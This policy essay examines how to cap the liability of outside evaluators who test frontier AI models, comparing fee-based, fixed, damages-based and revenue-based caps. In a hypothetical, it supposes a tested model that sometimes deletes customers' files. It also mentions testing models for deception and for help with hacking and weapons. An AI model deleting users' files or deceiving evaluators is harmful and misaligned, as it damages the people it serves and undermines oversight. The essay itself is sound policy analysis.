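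Developers' payments to evaluators are harder to establish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and that some decline. It adds that payment never depends on the result, but gives no amounts. The research nonprofit Epoch AI lists its work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in *Funders*. It says there that it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, but it gives no prices either. It may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, so the ones it lists are presumably larger.

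The examples below therefore assume a fee of $1 million. A reasonable range might run from $30,000 to $8 million, where the upper figure is about METR's total spending in 2024. With a multiple of 10, the cap would be between $300,000 and $80 million.

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free access to their models. It relies on donations, but refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, became a for-profit public benefit corporation in January 2026 because demand for its evaluations had grown quickly and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Brundage and colleagues say the field is funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, and estimate that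 it employs only a few hundred people full-time, including those in government institutes.

### A $1 million fee beside a $1 billion harm

An evaluator that charges a $1 million fee, with liability capped at 10 times that fee, can owe at most $10 million. That is 1 per cent of a $1 billion harm and about 0.00006 per cent of $16 trillion, Weil's estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States.

Raising the multiple (k) increases the evaluator's share of the harm, but it also means the evaluator can tolerate only a smaller chance of having to pay. If the harm exceeds the cap, no fee covers the evaluator's costs once that chance (q × p) reaches 1 in k.

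| Fee multiple (k) | Cap on a $1 million fee | Share of a $1 billion harm | Share of a $16 trillion harm | Chance of paying at which no fee is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 million | 1 per cent | 0.00006 per cent | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | $100 million | 10 per cent | 0.0006 per cent | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | 100 per cent | 0.006 per cent | 1 in 1,000 |
| 16 million | $16 trillion | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 1 in 16 million |

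A cap of $1 billion thus needs a multiple of 1,000, and the participation condition then fails once the chance of paying reaches 1 in 1,000. The exception is when the harm is exactly $1 billion, because the evaluator's liability then stops at that amount however high its fee goes. If its work costs $800,000, it can break even at that same chance of paying by charging $1.8 million. At the original fee of $1 million, it can break even only if the chance is no more than 1 in 5,000.

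An auditor can estimate its chance of being sued from decades of settlements. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, so an evaluator whose liability is capped at 1,000 times its fee couldn't tell whether its chance of paying was 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000. On a $1 million fee, its expected loss would be $2 million at the higher probability and only $20,000 at the lower one. A cautious evaluator would probably turn the work down.

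### The evaluator's own money, and whether anyone could collect it

An evaluator may not have enough assets to pay damages even if they are capped at $10 million. METR, for example, had net assets of $5.4 million at the end of 2024, according to ProPublica. Raising the multiple from 10 to 1,000 would give an evaluator of that size no further reason to be careful.

Some nonprofits have raised more. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments that this AI safety organisation received in 2025, and Epoch AI lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. But donors give this money for research, and an organisation that spends it on salaries won't have it when a claim arrives years later. If it kept tens of millions of dollars in reserve for damages, some donors might give elsewhere.

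A large accounting firm, by contrast, can easily pay $10 million, so the fee multiple limits its liability, and raising the multiple would make it more careful. Langenbucher cites a report that PwC has gone furthest among the Big Four in selling AI assurance. A high multiple might therefore work as intended on PwC while having no additional effect on a specialist with $5 million.

Insurance could close that gap if it covered the right claims. The European Union's AI Act requires notified bodies, the accredited organisations that certify certain high-risk AI systems, to carry liability insurance. The Act doesn't make clear whose claims the policy must cover, but Langenbucher thinks it more likely means claims by the company that hired the notified body than claims by people the AI system has injured.

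Victims also have to be able to collect. After a $1 billion cyberattack, courts would still be open and an evaluator could still pay. But with 10,000 victims, a $10 million cap comes to $1,000 each before legal costs, so few would sue the evaluator individually. In the worst catastrophes, as Weil points out, the legal system might not function in any meaningful way. The chance of collecting (q) would then be close to zero, and neither a higher multiple nor a richer evaluator would change the amount the evaluator expected to pay.

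The evaluator's expected payment is therefore q × p times the smallest of three amounts: the harm, the cap and what the evaluator can pay. For a $1 billion harm and an evaluator that can pay $5.4 million, the smallest is $5.4 million. If legislators then raised only the multiple, the expected payment would not change.

### What a $10 million penalty could still influence

Ten million dollars is ten times what the evaluator charges for the job. That could be enough to affect how it treats a failure it has already found.

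Suppose the evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years, so the client is worth $1 million to it. It discovers that a model sometimes deletes customers' files. There is a 30 per cent chance that this will cause losses of $50 million after release, and half of all claims against the evaluator succeed. If it leaves the problem out of its report, it expects to pay $1.5 million (15 per cent of the $10 million cap). That is more than the client is worth, so it should report the problem.

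Now suppose the evaluator instead discovers a flaw with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million, not far below the $15 million in the first case. But the evaluator's expected penalty for hiding the flaw is only $50,000, because its liability is capped at $10 million and it will probably never have to pay. Capped liability therefore deters the evaluator much more from hiding a likely accident than from hiding a rare catastrophe.

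Legislators could remove the cap for dishonest evaluators, as the Australian schemes do, but an evaluator with $5.4 million would have the same expected loss from hiding the flaw, $27,000, with or without the cap. Punishing concealment would require a penalty other than damages, such as loss of a licence or, in serious cases, prosecution.

The cap could also give an evaluator a reason to run a cheap test. The table shows how much each piece of work must reduce the chance of harm to be worth its cost, assuming every claim succeeds. The last column gives the figure for someone who had to bear the whole $1 billion.

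| Work | Cost | Reduction needed with a $10 million cap | Reduction needed if bearing $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench on GPT-4.5 | $197 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 5.1 million |
| GAIA Level 3 on GPT-4.5 | $1,265 | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 790,000 |
| Long-document test on GPT-4 | $5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Six people for two months | $300,000 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 3,300 |

An evaluator that thought a $1,265 test might cut the chance of harm by 1 in 5,000 would run it. It would not put six people on the model for two months unless it expected them to cut the chance by about three percentage points, which is more than the total risk in most of the examples here. (These benchmarks show what computing costs. None of them is enough to tell whether a model is safe, and someone also has to set up the test and interpret the results.)

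Some of the most informative evaluation work is expensive. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it wanted to know whether someone could retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks. It invited outside assessors to review its experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise. Making an outside assessor liable for $10 million would not have given it those resources.

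Developers also control how much time evaluators have. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. Some face severe limits on how many queries they can send, and some have had a developer update the model halfway through the evaluation. An evaluator that faces a penalty can refuse to sign rushed work, but it can't make the developer delay a release.

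### Evaluators that charge nothing

If the cap were only a multiple of fees, an evaluator that charges no fees, as METR does, would have a cap of zero and would owe nothing even if it had been reckless.

The law could count the model access that developers provide as part of the fee. At ten times fees, $200,000 of credits would produce a cap of $2 million. But an evaluator that asked for twice as many credits to test twice as thoroughly would double its own maximum liability. Ignoring credits would also cause problems, because OpenAI pays some assessors with them, and any developer could lower the cap by switching from cash to credits.

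A fee multiple would also encourage evaluators to stop charging. Suppose liability is capped at ten times the fee, and one evaluator charges $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of paying the full $10 million. Its liability costs it $100,000 on average. Another evaluator does the same work free, funded by a $1 million grant from a foundation, and expects to owe nothing. The developer could even give the foundation the money for the grant. A company with other products could also give away its evaluations and earn its money from those products. Apollo Research, for instance, has a separate team building tools that monitor AI agents, so a law would have to settle whether sales of such tools to a developer count as fees when setting the cap for evaluating that developer's models.

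More free evaluation might be welcome because a developer can't threaten to withhold a fee it doesn't pay. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to end evaluators' dependence on developers' money. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, or the whole industry through a levy could pay for evaluations. They recommend more research before anyone picks one. In each case the developer would pay the evaluator nothing directly, so a cap based on the client's fee would fall to zero just as the evaluator became more independent.

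Legislators could prevent this by counting all payments for the evaluation, whoever makes them, or by estimating a reasonable charge, as the Australian scheme for chartered accountants did. A reasonable charge would be harder to estimate for AI evaluations, because they vary greatly and few prices are published.

Neither solution deals with the evaluator's other reason to please a developer. Unlike an auditor, an unpaid evaluator has no fees to lose, but it does want access to the developer's next model. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies and that this affected how it designed the exercise, including its offer of a "silent exit" to the companies. METR was candid about this, and it sent the companies its draft only to notify them, not to get their approval. But the report shows that an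 evaluator can depend on a developer that has never paid it, and a cap based on fees does not measure that dependence.

### What would trigger liability

Unlike auditors, who certify their clients' accounts, most AI evaluators certify nothing. Brundage and colleagues find that outside evaluators mostly measure what models can do and seldom verify a developer's claims, partly because developers rarely make claims specific enough to verify. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, adds that some outside assessors mainly supply expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing.

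For two of its releases, OpenAI asked specialists to test biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request. The specialists then filled in a survey scoring how much the model would help an expert compared with a novice. A biologist who fills in such a survey has not approved the model, and could hardly be strictly liable if somebody later used it to make a weapon.

The simplest rule would make an evaluator pay whenever a model it had tested caused a catastrophe. This would discourage evaluators from testing the most dangerous models, because one that gave a clear warning, which the developer ignored, would owe as much as one that found nothing wrong. If the law excused evaluators that had warned of the danger, they would warn about everything in every report, and readers would learn nothing from the warnings.

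Another rule would make the evaluator pay only if its report was false. That is closer to auditing, but a report that a model solved 40 per cent of a set of hacking problems would still be true if someone later used the model to attack a power grid. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behaviour an evaluation uncovers is only a lower limit on the harm a system could do, so almost any disaster could follow an accurate report of test results.

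Strict liability could work better for a specific claim. An evaluator might certify that on 1 March a particular version of a model, with its safeguards on, refused at least 99 per cent of requests for help with a defined list of dangerous tasks. If the model refused only 80 per cent and someone used it for one of those tasks, the evaluator would owe up to the cap, however carefully it had worked. A court would still have to decide whether the claim was true, which is difficult if the result depends on how the tester words the requests.

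Evaluators would respond by making as few claims as possible and keeping them narrow. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator that is liable only for what it certifies. To stop evaluators from certifying only trivia, a regulator would have to specify which claims matter, and the field has not yet agreed on them.

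Langenbucher doubts that strict liability fits AI gatekeepers. An evaluator usually sees only the part of a system that bears on one question, such as bias or robustness, but the public tends to read a certificate as approval of the whole product. Strict liability would thus fall on someone with too little access to prevent harm cheaply. This objection is strong against liability for every harm a model causes, but weaker against liability for a specific claim, since an evaluator that lacked the access to check the claim could decline to certify it.

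Langenbucher also describes a case in which strict liability might have helped. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, did the assessments that PIP needed to sell the implants in Europe. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or look through PIP's business records, and left any liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV had met its obligations. French courts found it negligent, which allowed thousands of victims to claim compensation.

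Under capped strict liability, the courts would not have had to settle that dispute over fault, since the implants plainly did not match their paperwork. But those thousands of women would have had to share a multiple of TÜV's fee. Defects in AI evaluation are also seldom as clear as the use of the wrong silicone.

### Tracing harm to an evaluation

Even with a clear trigger, a victim would have to connect the harm to the evaluation. Suppose someone uses an AI model in a cyberattack. The victim has to show that:

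1. the attacker used this model and not another one;
2. the model was still essentially the version that the evaluator tested;
3. the evaluator's claim covered this kind of attack;
4. a correct finding would have stopped the developer from releasing the model, or made it fix the problem.

If the chances of proving these four things are 80, 70, 50 and 50 per cent, each assuming success on those before it, the victim wins 14 per cent of the time. The evaluator would then expect to pay $1.4 million after a catastrophe instead of $10 million. Removing the need to prove fault wouldn't make any of the four easier to prove.

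The second point may become harder to prove within weeks. Brundage and colleagues report that developers often change their systems after outside testing, by retraining the model, adjusting the software around it or running a cheaper version when demand is high. They recommend that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. This would protect evaluators from claims about a system they never saw, but it would also let a developer end its evaluator's liability by releasing an update.

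The fourth point is easiest to prove where the law forbids release without the evaluator's approval. If testing is voluntary, the developer can argue that it would have released the model anyway, and the evaluator has an interest in agreeing.

Several evaluators may also have worked on the same model. OpenAI arranged for outside groups to test GPT-5 for offensive hacking, long autonomous tasks, deception and help with laboratory work. An autonomous cyberattack would involve at least two of these areas. If two evaluators were each liable for up to $10 million, victims might recover $20 million, but each evaluator would blame the other's tests.

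Victims may not be able to see the evidence. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published make the assessor's work and the agreement's terms confidential, and require OpenAI's written approval before the assessor publishes. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. If a developer removed a caveat during such a review, a court would have to decide whether the evaluator should pay for a report that was more reassuring than the one it had written. A strict liability law would need to let evaluators publish their own conclusions, or at least give a regulator an unedited copy of their report.

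### Other ways to set the cap

Legislators could base the cap on something larger instead of the fee. The alternatives below use the same $1 million evaluation and $1 billion harm, and a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion, the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for requiring a licensed verifier.

**A fixed minimum.** The law could set the cap at ten times the fee or $50 million, whichever is higher. The evaluator would then owe up to 5 per cent of the $1 billion, even if it had worked free. If its chance of paying the full $50 million were 1 in 1,000, this would cost it an average of $50,000 per evaluation, which a $1 million fee could cover but a $30,000 fee could not. METR's net assets in 2024 would have covered about a tenth of the $50 million, so small evaluators would need insurance, and those that charge nothing would need donors to pay the premiums.

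The minimum cover could rise with how much the evaluator vouches for. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from short audits of a particular system to continuous checks that could rule out serious deception by the developer. A law might require $1 million at the lowest level and $50 million or more at the highest, although the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

**A percentage of the damages**, like the $50 million minimum, applies even to free work. At 5 per cent, the evaluator would owe the same $50 million for $1 billion of harm, but less for smaller harms and more for larger ones. For a $20 million accident it would owe $1 million, compared with the full $20 million under the minimum. With $5.4 million, it could pay its share of any harm up to $108 million. For a $16 trillion catastrophe it would owe $800 billion, which no evaluator or insurer could pay. A percentage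 therefore suits the accidents that courts can deal with, but it needs a ceiling if large firms are to accept it.

The cap could be a percentage of the developer's revenue. The best precedent is a 2020 proposal by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to advise on cybersecurity, to make software companies liable for vulnerabilities in their products. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, reports that the proposal capped liability at 15 per cent of the company's annual revenue. At that rate, the cap for a developer with $5 billion of annual revenue would be $750 million, or three quarters of the $1 billion harm.

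But the Commission's cap applied to the company that made the product, which has the revenue. An evaluator that owed $750 million on a $1 million job would owe 750 times its fee, and one with only $5.4 million could pay no more than that. The developer could promise to reimburse the evaluator, but then the evaluator would have little to lose from bad work.

Musser also points out that the proposal doesn't make clear whether its 15 per cent cap applies to each plaintiff separately or to all of them together. Any cap for evaluators would have to avoid this ambiguity. If the cap applies to each plaintiff, a software company whose customers include 425 of the 500 largest American companies could owe them 6,375 per cent of its annual revenue. If it applies to all plaintiffs together, the first to win in court may take everything, which gives each of them a reason to sue quickly. By contrast, Musser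 says, European caps on fines, such as the AI Act's 7 per cent of revenue, work because only a few regulators can impose them.

Musser's solution is to let the defendant combine all the claims into one compulsory class action, and have the court divide a fixed fund among the victims. This would suit an evaluator's $10 million cap, since no victim could take the whole amount by suing first. Musser suggests setting the fund at a percentage of annual profits, which would not work for an AI developer that loses money. A cap based on revenue can also fail. Brundage and colleagues point out that some frontier developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritize releasing products. A developer with a dangerous model and nothing to sell would have a cap of zero, just like an evaluator that charges no fee.

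The cap could be a percentage of the cost of training the model, which a developer incurs whether or not it sells anything. If a developer spent $500 million on a model, a 15 per cent cap would be $75 million. Measuring the cost would lead to disputes, because developers use the same staff, data and computers for many models. Training cost is also an unreliable guide to danger. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying on the computing power used in a model's initial training, since later training and the computing a model uses while answering have both become more important. If developers learned to train equally capable models for half the money, the cap would halve while the possible harm stayed the same. Training cost, like revenue, also measures the developer's ability to pay rather than the evaluator's.

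Applying the Commission's formula to the evaluator's own revenue would give a much smaller cap. METR's revenue in 2024 was $13.6 million, almost all of it from donations, according to ProPublica. Fifteen per cent of that is about $2 million, which METR could have paid from its net assets. Because donations count as revenue, working for free would not reduce the cap to zero. Two million dollars is 0.2 per cent of a $1 billion harm, but that much liability would still make it worthwhile for METR to run a $1,265 test that cut the chance of harm by about 1 in 1,600. The formula is much less suitable for an accounting firm with $20 billion of revenue, which would risk $3 billion on a $1 million job. Such a firm would refuse the work or do it through a small subsidiary.

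| Basis of the cap | Most the evaluator owes for a $1 billion harm | Most it owes for a $16 trillion harm | If the evaluator charges nothing | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the fee | $10 million | $10 million | Zero | A large firm, or a small one with insurance |
| Minimum of $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | A large firm or an insurer |
| 5 per cent of damages | $50 million | $800 billion | Unchanged | A large firm or an insurer for the smaller harm; nobody for the larger |
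| 15 per cent of the developer's revenue | $750 million | $750 million | Unchanged | The developer; perhaps a very large audit firm |
| 15 per cent of a $500 million training cost | $75 million | $75 million | Unchanged | The developer, a large firm or an insurer |
| 15 per cent of the evaluator's revenue (METR, 2024) | $2 million | $2 million | Unchanged | The evaluator |

A specialist evaluator could never pay the caps that would compensate victims best. A law could therefore set two limits. The developer might owe up to 15 per cent of its revenue, and the evaluator up to a few million dollars that it has or can insure. In the example, victims of a $1 billion harm would receive up to $750 million from the developer and $2 million from the evaluator. The evaluator's share would add little to their compensation, but it would give the evaluator a reason to run the cheap tests and to report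 an accident it saw coming. After a $16 trillion catastrophe, the two payments together would cover less than 0.005 per cent of the loss.
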